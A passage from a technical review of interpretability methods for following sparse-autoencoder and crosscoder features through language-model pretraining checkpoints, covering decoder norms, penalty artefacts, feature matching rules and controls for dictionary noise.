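A value of $r$ near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong at both. For the early and late checkpoints in the example, $r = 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9$. With three checkpoints, we can divide each norm by the sum of all three or by the largest.

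| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of the sum | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Share of the feature's own maximum | 0.11 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The share of the sum depends on the number of checkpoints. A feature with equal norms at 32 checkpoints has a share of only 0.03 at each, although it is at full strength throughout. For long series, the share of the maximum is easier to interpret. Ge et al. and He et al. both plot their features this way.

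The norms of different features are not directly comparable. Multiplying the example's norms by four and dividing its activations by four gives norms of 0.4, 2.4 and 3.6 without changing the loss. As He and colleagues point out, only the shape of a feature's curve is meaningful, not its height. This affects fixed cut-offs such as the one Ge and colleagues use, which counts a feature as present wherever its norm exceeds 0.3. That cut-off would include two checkpoints in the original example and all three after the rescaling. A cut-off on the norm's share of its maximum would avoid this problem.

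The norms also depend on the scale of the activations, which can change greatly during training. Ge and colleagues therefore rescale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length, so a feature's norm reflects its size relative to everything else in the activation. In a GPT-2 model, the vectors that encode a token's position were very large at the start of training. After rescaling, features present since initialisation looked weak at first and peaked later, because the position vectors initially made up most of the activations' length.

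Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder norms track something in the model, using a crosscoder with 6,144 features. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of single checkpoints to predict whether a given crosscoder feature was active. The classifiers made smaller errors at checkpoints where the feature's norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm. The norm is therefore a good guide to how easily a linear classifier can tell from a checkpoint's activations whether the feature is active.

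The relative decoder norm is a less reliable guide to how much the model uses a feature. Bayazit and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effect on verb agreement at two checkpoints. Over four agreement tasks and three pairs of checkpoints, the rank correlation between the ratio of these effects and the relative decoder norm averaged 0.79 in Pythia-1B and 0.84 in OLMo-1B. For one task at the earliest Pythia pair, it was only 0.32. Their own measure, which compares estimated effects on the task, had an average correlation of about 0.95 in both models. Each correlation covers only ten features, but the gap between the two measures makes sense, since later layers can make little use of a large contribution or depend heavily on a small one.

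### Crosscoders for activations and for weights

Researchers have applied crosscoders to pretraining in three quite different ways.

| | Ge and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle-layer activations | Middle-layer activations | Rows of the readout matrix |
| Models | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, OLMo-2-7B |
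| Checkpoints per crosscoder | 32 | 2 or 3 | 32 |
| Features | 6,144 to 98,304 (160M), 32,768 (6.9B) | 16,384 | 24,576 or 32,768 |
| Training data | 800 million tokens | 400 million tokens | Every row, 300 passes |

Ge and colleagues placed 20 of their 32 checkpoints before step 10,000 and spread the other 12 over the rest of training. At each checkpoint, their crosscoder explained about as much of the variance as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active features. At the final checkpoint, it had a slightly better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. This is surprising because the crosscoder uses the same feature activations to reconstruct all 32 checkpoints. One possible reason is that its encoder receives model activations from all 32 checkpoints for every token, while an SAE receives them from only one.

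The disadvantage of a crosscoder is its size. With 98,304 features for 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, it has $2 \times 32 \times 98{,}304 \times 768$, or about 4.8 billion, encoder and decoder weights, thirty times as many as the model has. Separate SAEs of the same width would have the same total, but a researcher can train them one after another, whereas the crosscoder needs the activations of all 32 checkpoints at once.

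Ge and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on every second checkpoint of their schedule and found nearly the same overall trends at a coarser resolution. The later starting point in He and colleagues' control on readout weights made more of a difference.

Bayazit and colleagues kept their crosscoders small enough to train on one GPU, which took about six hours for a pair of checkpoints and twelve for a triplet. To test the reconstructions, they replaced the model's original activations with them and measured how much the prediction loss rose. They describe the increase as mostly below 0.2, which is true of 17 of their 27 measurements. Nearly all the exceptions are at the later checkpoints of a comparison.

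| Pythia-1B crosscoder | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128M and 1B tokens | 0.00 | 0.07 | |
| 1B and 4B | 0.05 | 0.18 | |
| 4B and 286B | 0.15 | 0.48 | |
| 1B, 4B and 286B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, an increase of 0.54 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.7 times lower on average. The small increases at early checkpoints are weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than they seem, because the loss of a model that already predicts badly has little room to rise. The crosscoder thus leaves out the most at the final checkpoint, and a feature that seems to have vanished by then could be in the part it leaves out.

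He and colleagues applied the method to weights. Their crosscoder takes each token's readout row at 32 checkpoints as input, where earlier crosscoders used the token's activations. Each feature is a direction shared by the rows of a group of tokens. Training needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in text samples. The four main dictionaries explain 81 to 92 percent of the variance, with 1.2 to 2.3 percent of the features active for an average row.

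These percentages come from the same rows used to train the dictionaries, which are large for the amount of data. A crosscoder with 24,576 features has 49,152 encoder and decoder vectors per checkpoint, nearly as many as the 50,304 rows of Pythia-1B. As a partial check on memorisation, He and colleagues interpolated the weights of a smaller, 8,192-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M to eight checkpoints left out of its training. The explained variance stayed within about one percentage point of the fit on the training checkpoints. But the tokens were the same, and all eight checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later, when the readout was changing slowly.

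Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the final readout of Pythia-1B with its reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.23 nats and the top prediction stayed the same for 70 percent of tokens. With the 8,192-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M, which explains 78 percent of the variance overall, the loss rose by 3.76 nats. They attribute this to errors in the overall scale of the scores.

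### Early norms that reflect later features

The shared activation combines information from all checkpoints, so a feature can have a decoder norm above zero at an early checkpoint even if the early model did not have that feature. The norm may be above zero only because the early activations differ, on average, on the tokens where the later feature fires.

Suppose the late model represents "people", "students", "bloggers" and "teachers" with one direction for groups of humans. The early model has four unrelated directions for these words, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The crosscoder feature fires with strength 1 on all four words, which are equally common, and no other feature accounts for them. Without a sparsity penalty, the best early decoder direction is the average of the early activations on these tokens:

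$$d^{(\mathrm{early})} = \tfrac{1}{4}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4), \qquad \lVert d^{(\mathrm{early})} \rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The early norm is half the length of a word's own direction, even though the early model does not group the four words together. For a class of $n$ words, the norm would be $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that length, so the problem is worst for narrow features. It can arise even at step 0, because an untrained model gives every token its own random embedding. Ge and colleagues find features that exist from initialisation, and these are the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M.

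Their linear classifiers would not detect this error. In the early model, a classifier would perfectly separate the four words from all others by looking for any of the four directions. This result shows only that the activations contain information about the class, which is true of every class of words if the model can tell words apart. Showing that the early model treats the class as a unit requires other evidence. A dictionary trained on the early checkpoint alone could provide some evidence if it contains a feature that fires on all four words. An intervention could provide more if changing that feature alters the model's predictions in the same way for all four.

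### Lasting features that look short-lived

The sparsity penalty can produce the opposite error, making a feature that several checkpoints share look specific to one of them. One way is by shrinking weak contributions to zero. For a feature that is either off or on with strength 1, the L1 shrinkage already seen in SAEs makes each decoder norm $\lambda/2$ smaller than the length of the true contribution, or zero if that length is less than $\lambda/2$. With true lengths of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 at the three checkpoints and $\lambda = 0.6$, the fitted norms are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, as in the example above. The early contribution is a third as long as the late one, but its fitted norm is only a ninth as large. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the early norm is zero, and the feature appears to have formed after the early checkpoint.

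Ge et al. and He et al. replace the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large contributions. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.07 at 2, so strong contributions hardly shrink. Weak ones still shrink almost as much as under L1, so the change corrects a feature's measured strength more at its peak than when it first emerges.

The penalty can also fail to prevent a lasting feature from splitting in two. If a feature has activation $f$ and norms $a$ and $b$ at two checkpoints, its penalty as a single shared feature is $\lambda f(a + b)$. Two separate features, one with norms $a$ and 0 and the other with norms 0 and $b$, have the same total penalty, $\lambda f a + \lambda f b$. If the firing pattern has changed slightly between the checkpoints, the two separate features will also reconstruct the activations better.

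The penalty that Ge and colleagues use also adds up a separate term for each checkpoint, so it too stays the same when one feature is split into two that each cover some of the checkpoints. The penalty that He and colleagues use is lower after a split. For each feature it adds $q(1 + q/0.01)$, where $q$ is roughly the fraction of rows and checkpoints at which the feature is active. A feature with $q = 0.02$ adds 0.06, while two features that each cover half of its checkpoints, with $q = 0.01$ each, add 0.04 together.

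Ge and colleagues argue that the limited number of features discourages splitting, since a duplicate takes up room that the crosscoder could use for something else. This protection should weaken as dictionaries grow, and they found that it does. In a crosscoder with 98,304 features, three separate features fired on long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. At any checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one feature of this kind was present, but the total number over training increased with dictionary size. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare and saw them mostly among features that fire often.

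Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder for OLMo-1B may contain an example. Features 675 and 10692 are both described as detecting regular plural nouns. Feature 675 had all of its estimated effect on verb agreement at 4 billion tokens, while feature 10692 had all of its estimated effect at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one representation of plural nouns with another, or the crosscoder may have split a single representation that lasted through both checkpoints. Comparing when the two features fire on the same text would help decide between these explanations.

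Much of the evidence on these artefacts comes from comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version, where a feature found only in the chat model looks like something fine-tuning added. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret. An L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B marks many features as exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has them.

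Researchers often choose the strength of the penalty by habit. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compares base and chat versions of Gemma 2, used 16,384 features, an L1 weight of 2, a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 4,096. It describes these values as defaults based on intuition, without systematic tuning. Bayazit and colleagues used the same four values for pretraining checkpoints. An L1 weight that suits two finished models could easily be too high for a feature that is still weak and just forming, so it would be worth checking how many features change category when the weight is halved.

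One remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values across a batch of tokens. This removes the pressure to shrink weak contributions. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the two features would take up two places in the quota instead of one. In the Gemma comparison, the change greatly reduces the number of falsely exclusive features.

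Another remedy leaves the crosscoder as it is and measures each suspicious feature again without a penalty. Let $y^{(c)}$ be the part of the activation that the other features do not explain. The best direction for feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is then

$$\tilde{d}_i^{(c)} = \frac{\sum f_i\, y^{(c)}}{\sum f_i^2},$$

where the sums run over tokens. If this vector is long at a checkpoint where the decoder norm is near zero, the penalty has probably hidden a real contribution. To find a split feature, the researcher also has to leave its suspected duplicate out of the explanation, since the duplicate would otherwise account for the same activity. In comparisons of base and chat models it can be enough to fit a single scaling factor for a fixed direction, but directions rotate too much during pretraining for that.

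But removing the penalty makes the other error more likely. In the example of the four words, this formula gives an early norm of 0.5 for a class that the early model does not have. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ would reduce the norm to 0.2, and $\lambda = 1$ would remove it. No setting of $\lambda$ can separate faint but real features from correlates of later features, because both appear as small contributions at early checkpoints.

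### When to prefer a crosscoder

A crosscoder is better than separate dictionaries for following many features through one training run, especially for measuring their relative strength or how their directions rotate. Noise between separate dictionaries would obscure gradual trends. The crosscoder also uses one list of features for all checkpoints, which makes it easy to select features for closer study.

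Separate dictionaries are better than a crosscoder for finding out what one checkpoint represents on its own, because no information from later training can enter them. They are also better for features whose firing pattern changes, which a crosscoder has to split or average. They are easier to extend, since adding a checkpoint to a crosscoder normally means retraining it.

To establish when a feature first existed, it makes sense to use both a crosscoder and separate SAEs. The crosscoder can narrow the search to a few checkpoints. Two or three SAEs with different random initializations, each trained on one of those checkpoints alone, can then show whether the feature appears there without data from the later model. Training two or three SAEs for each of these few checkpoints takes far less compute than training separate dictionaries for the full series.

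## Matching features and allowing for dictionary noise

To follow a feature through separately trained dictionaries, a researcher has to find its counterpart in each one. This requires a measure of similarity, a rule for pairing features and a minimum similarity for accepting a pair. The researcher also has to allow for features that a dictionary missed, and can estimate how often this happens by training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint.

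### Decoder cosine and firing-pattern correlation

One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

Studies that compare dictionaries trained from different random seeds usually accept a pair of features as a match if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or above, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so chance matches should be very rare. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this for Pythia-70M by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries. The rotation preserves all angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other, and no pair reached 0.7 afterward.

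Decoder cosine works well for two dictionaries of one model. Between checkpoints it can fail, because a direction may rotate while the feature keeps firing on the same tokens, as in case A of the toy model. Stecher and colleagues therefore match features by firing pattern. They run both checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and compute the Pearson correlation between the activations $a_u(s)$ and $a_v(s)$ of two features over all tokens $s$:

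$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)(a_v(s) - \bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s) - \bar a_v)^2}}$$

They accept a match if $r$ is at least 0.5. For rare features that are either off or on with strength 1, $r$ is roughly the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the geometric mean of their separate totals. Two features that fire on 100 tokens each reach 0.5 if they share 50. But a feature that fires on 200 tokens also has a correlation of about 0.5 with one that fires on only 50 of them, since $50/\sqrt{200 \times 50} = 0.5$, so a broad feature can be matched to a much narrower one. The correlation is also unreliable for rare features, because a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire only about twice in the whole sample.

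For a fixed model, cosine similarity and activation correlation mostly agree. Lim and colleagues took features that had a cosine match in every other dictionary and correlated their activations with those of their matches. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

Neither measure tests whether matched features have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this in vision models by checking whether removing a feature's match reproduced the effect of removing the feature. Out of 640 sampled features, 50 passed the test in all four other dictionaries in one setting, 211 in a second and 368 in a third. Features that match by direction or firing pattern may therefore still differ in function.

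### Pairing the features

Suppose an early dictionary has features A, B and C, a later one has features 1, 2 and 3, and their firing patterns have these correlations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Greedy matching starts with the highest correlation, so it pairs A with 1 at 0.82. Feature 1 is then taken, and the next pairs are C with 3 at 0.41 and B with 2 at 0.30. Only the first pair reaches 0.5, so B would count as a feature that died and 2 as one that was born, although each correlates at about 0.8 with a feature in the other dictionary.

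The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Moving A from 1 to 2 lowers A's correlation by 0.04 but frees feature 1 for B, whose correlation rises by 0.50. The resulting pairs are A with 2 at 0.78, B with 1 at 0.80 and C with 3 at 0.41, for a total of 1.99 instead of 1.53. Two pairs now reach 0.5, but C and 3 remain unmatched because their correlation is too low.

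Maximising the total can also lose a match if the threshold is applied afterwards. With rows (0.55, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.05), the Hungarian algorithm chooses the two pairs at 0.48 (total 0.96) over the pairs at 0.55 and 0.05 (total 0.60). Neither chosen pair reaches a threshold of 0.5, but greedy matching would have kept the pair at 0.55. Setting every value below the threshold to zero before the assignment avoids this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, get a similar result by linking every pair above the threshold and finding the largest one-to-one matching among the links. They also use a stricter rule, exclusive matching, which keeps a link only if neither feature has another link. In the three-by-three example, exclusive matching keeps no pairs, because A is linked to both 1 and 2, and 1 is linked to both A and B.

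A simpler rule matches each feature to its most similar counterpart, even if several features share that counterpart. In large dictionaries of a fixed model, the choice of rule makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that 97.8 percent of the features that matched under either this rule or the Hungarian algorithm matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same overlap with both rules. The choice may matter more between checkpoints, where one feature can have several partial counterparts.

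### When features split or merge

One-to-one matching cannot represent a feature that divides into several. Suppose the early dictionary has one feature for both "people" and "students", and the later dictionary has a separate feature for each word. If the words are equally common, each narrow feature has a correlation of about $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$ with the broad one. Both correlations exceed 0.5, but only one narrow feature can be matched to the broad one, so the other counts as newly born. If a broad feature divides into five equal parts, each has a correlation of about 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the result is one death and five births. Merges produce the same errors with births and deaths swapped.

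This can happen even if the model has not changed, because dictionaries split features as their size varies. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations and followed their features for words starting with "a". The SAE with 512 features had a single feature that fired on nearly all such words. At 2,048 features, separate features covered the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as", and the most general remaining feature fired on only 24 to 39 percent of the words with those prefixes. At 131,072 features, the SAE had both narrow features and a general one that fired on at least 93 percent of those words.

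They explain this with a model of limited capacity. With room for only one feature, an SAE represents pets in general. With two, it does best with one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so neither fires on all pets. With three, it can represent pets, dogs and cats separately. The "a" feature was no longer lost at medium sizes when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. Splitting may therefore depend more on too strict a limit on active features than on the total number of features. A value of $k$ that suits one checkpoint could be too low for another, so keeping the settings constant over training does not rule out artificial splits.

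Before counting an unmatched feature as new, it makes sense to check whether an earlier feature was already active on almost all of its tokens. If this is true of several later features for the same earlier feature, the researcher can add up their activations and correlate the sum with the earlier feature's activations. In the example with five equal parts, the sum would have a correlation of 1 with the broad feature, even though each part's own correlation is below 0.5.

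### From pairs to lineages

Stecher and colleagues match each checkpoint only to the next one and join the matches into a lineage, which starts at a feature's first appearance and ends at the first failed match. This lets a feature change gradually, but small changes can add up. Suppose a feature fires equally on "students", "teachers" and "nurses" at the first checkpoint, then on "teachers", "nurses" and "doctors", then on "nurses", "doctors" and "lawyers", and finally on "doctors", "lawyers" and "judges". Each match has a correlation of about 0.67 and passes easily, yet the first and last features have no word in common. Comparing the first and last features of each lineage directly would reveal this.

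A single poor dictionary can also split a lineage in two. If a feature disappears at one checkpoint and an almost identical one appears at the next, the dictionary at the first of these checkpoints probably missed it. Matching features two checkpoints apart, as well as those at adjacent checkpoints, would repair many such gaps but make chance matches more likely.

### How far dictionaries of one model disagree

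Paulo and Belrose compared two Pythia-160M dictionaries that were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. The two shared 42 percent of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose used a strict test. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

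Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in a second dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, the legal feature would have looked like something the model had clearly gained or lost.

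Overlap also depends on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that it decreased as they added features and increased with longer training. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for a Gemini embedding model, which converts a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary with 4,096 features, 72.6 percent of the directions had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. These results may not carry over to a language model's residual stream, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a natural next test.

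The two studies interpret such numbers differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the model's true features. Peng and colleagues argue that there is a fixed set of basic features and that dictionaries recover the most common ones first. If so, a feature missing from a dictionary can still be in the model, and it makes sense to correct for missed features. If the unmatched features are instead arbitrary divisions, there is no clear answer to whether one of them persisted.

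Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence that both situations occur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent.

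The unstable features together occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and their subspace in one dictionary was a good approximation of their subspace in another, so they were not random directions. Individual features can fail to match even when the subspace is the same. Suppose one dictionary places three features in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places three in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature's best match has a cosine of 0.5, so all three count as lost, although both sets span the plane.

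In a synthetic test with 80 unrestricted features and 20 features confined to a plane, dictionaries recovered the unrestricted ones almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause. The result suggests that a tracking study should compare the subspaces spanned by the unmatched features at two checkpoints. If the subspaces agree, the model may have kept the same information while the dictionary divided it differently.

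They also repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real. The control also matters for checkpoint studies because a model with random weights is equivalent to step 0 of training. If dictionaries agree much less at the start of training than at the end, matching will exaggerate early turnover even if the model changes at a steady rate.

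### Predicting which features will reappear

Training many dictionaries for each checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so it would help to identify the reliable features from a single dictionary. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a cosine match in both of the others and unstable if it had one in neither. They then tried to predict the label from six statistics of one dictionary, including how often and how strongly a feature fires.

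The best single predictor of a feature's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUROC |
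|---|---|
| All six statistics | 0.869 |
| Neighbour crowding alone | 0.816 |
| Firing frequency alone | 0.610 |

Features in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in placing each direction. Accidental matches are an unlikely explanation, even though features there have more nearby directions to match, because matched features in the most crowded regions had the most similar firing patterns.

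Researchers could use this predictor to weight lineages by reliability without training several dictionaries at every checkpoint, but nobody has shown that it works across checkpoints. The study excluded features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which are probably the hardest to classify. The predictor also transferred poorly between SAE training budgets, with an AUROC of 0.697 when fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at one billion. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until the statistics were rescaled for that model. Since the scale of activations can change greatly during pretraining, each checkpoint would probably need its own rescaling.

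### Why a study has to measure its own recovery rate

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Fewer than 10 percent of their features had a decoder match across seeds, compared with 64 percent for Lim and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Features | Requirement | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
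| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder, both other seeds | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Decoder | under 10% |

All of these studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7. Differences in dictionary size and training could explain much of the gap for Pythia-70M. In Lim and colleagues' study, 15 percent of the labelled features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 percent after one billion. Stecher and colleagues used a very small training budget and matched features by correlation, so none of these rates is a good guide to theirs.

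Features are also more likely to match between checkpoints if every dictionary in a series starts from the same weights than if each starts from independent random weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, the public Gemma Scope dictionaries all used the same seed, which probably helped another study match features between layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, raises a similar concern about archetypal dictionaries, which tie features to examples in the data. These dictionaries start from the same initial state, so they agree perfectly before any training.

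*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained its dictionaries for PaliGemma 2, a model for images and text, with a new seed and data order. Features with the same index in both runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and only 0.44 percent of features had their best match at a different index. Independent random starts would not preserve the indexing, so the dictionaries must have had a common starting point. These figures are a useful measure of noise for dictionaries adapted from an existing one, but not for dictionaries trained from scratch.

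### Making dictionaries more stable

Jedryszek and Crook tried to reduce the disagreement with weight regularisation, which adds a charge for large weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_w \big(\lVert W_{\mathrm{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Paulo and Belrose keep every decoder direction at length one, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. With $\lambda_w = 0.0001$, the share of live features that met their strict test rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

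The penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the features, leaving 1,699 of the original 16,384 with $k = 40$. The reproducible share rose from 2 percent of the full dictionary to 35 percent of the remaining features, but the number of reproducible features rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not compare the regularised dictionary with an ordinary one of the same size. For tracking, regularisation might give cleaner lineages for common features but lose many rare ones.

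Other kinds of SAE also trade accuracy for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
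| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

They largely avoided the trade-off by pooling features from several dictionaries. After removing near-duplicates, they built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But using this method in a checkpoint study would require training several dictionaries for every checkpoint before building the pooled ones.

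### Correcting the match rate

A simple correction separates missed features from lost ones. The percentages from here to the end of the frozen-model example are illustrative, except where a study is named. Let $s$ be the share of features that persist in the model, $q$ the share of persisting features that the second dictionary recovers and $m$ the share that the researcher matches between checkpoints. If the two kinds of loss are independent and there are no false matches, then

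$$m = s\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{m}{q}.$$

Suppose retraining the dictionary on the same checkpoint recovers 60 percent of features, and matching across two checkpoints recovers 45 percent. The estimated share of features that persisted is $s = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. On this estimate, 750 of 1,000 features persisted, and the second dictionary found 450 of them. Without the correction, the model would seem to have lost 55 percent of its features instead of 25 percent.

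If $q$ differs between the two checkpoints, the value should come from the later one, because a match requires the feature to appear in the later dictionary. Both match rates must use the same similarity measure, threshold and type of random start. With decoder cosine, $s$ includes only features that kept roughly the same direction, so a feature that rotated too far counts as lost.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Suppose half the features have a 95 percent chance of recovery and the other half have a 25 percent chance, which still gives an average of 60 percent. If all the hard-to-recover features disappeared, a match rate of 45 percent would mean that 95 percent of the easy ones persisted, or 47 percent of all features. If all the hard ones persisted, the same match rate would mean that 68 percent of the easy ones did too, bringing the total to 84 percent of all features.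 An average recovery rate of 60 percent and a match rate of 45 percent are therefore compatible with anywhere from 47 to 84 percent of features persisting.

Estimating $s$ separately for features with similar recovery rates narrows this range. Firing frequency is one way to group them, although Lim and colleagues' results suggest that neighbour crowding would work better. An estimate above 1 means that at least one assumption has failed or the samples are too small.

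### A lasting core in a model that never changed

Uneven recovery affects long lineages more. A researcher could train six dictionaries on one frozen checkpoint, each from a different random start, and treat them as if from six points in training. The model's features would be the same each time, so every break in a lineage would come from dictionary noise.

If every feature has a 60 percent chance of surviving each comparison, $0.6^5$, or 7.8 percent, of the lineages remain after five. If half have a 95 percent chance and half a 25 percent chance, the result is

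$$\frac{0.95^5 + 0.25^5}{2} \approx 0.39.$$

| Comparisons | Uniform 60% recovery | Half at 95%, half at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 4 | 13% | 41% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 39% |

The two cases look the same in a single comparison. Over five comparisons, the mixed case loses many features at first and then appears to keep a stable core, which consists almost entirely of features that are easy to recover. In a real series of checkpoints, the same curve would make the model appear to reorganise early in training and then settle.

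Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the mixed case is closer to reality. They found that 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of dictionaries. If each comparison were independent, these features alone would leave at least $0.52 \times 0.95^5$, or about 40 percent, of lineages intact after five comparisons. If every feature instead reappeared at the average rate of 75 percent, only 24 percent of lineages would remain intact.

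A study that finds a lasting core therefore also needs to run its matching procedure on a frozen model. If 39 percent of lineages survive on the frozen model and 39 percent survive across real checkpoints, the data give no evidence that the other features disappeared from the model. If only 20 percent survive across real checkpoints, the model probably did lose features, though dividing 20 by 39 to estimate the share that persisted again assumes that persistence and recovery are independent. Stecher and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with other seeds but did not report this control for their persistent carriers, so uneven recovery could explain some of the differences between the carriers and other features.

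### Controls to report

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. A study that tracks features over checkpoints should also report:

- The size, sparsity, training tokens, data order and random start of every dictionary, including whether different checkpoints had the same start.
- The similarity measure, pairing rule and threshold, with results for a slightly lower and a slightly higher threshold.
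- The rate of chance matches, using a randomly rotated dictionary for cosine or shuffled token positions for correlation.
- The recovery rate between dictionaries of the same checkpoint, measured early, midway and late in training and broken down by firing frequency.
- The number of lineages that survive when the full procedure runs on a frozen model.
- The similarity between the first and last feature of each lineage, and the number of births and deaths that could be splits or merges.
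- Which lineages recur with new dictionary seeds, as well as how many.

All of these controls use a single training run of the language model, so they cannot show whether a feature would recur in an independently trained model. The frozen-model chain requires the most extra training. For one layer, a study with seven checkpoints would need six additional dictionaries, compared with the 28 that Stecher and colleagues trained for each model.

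## Dating when features appear

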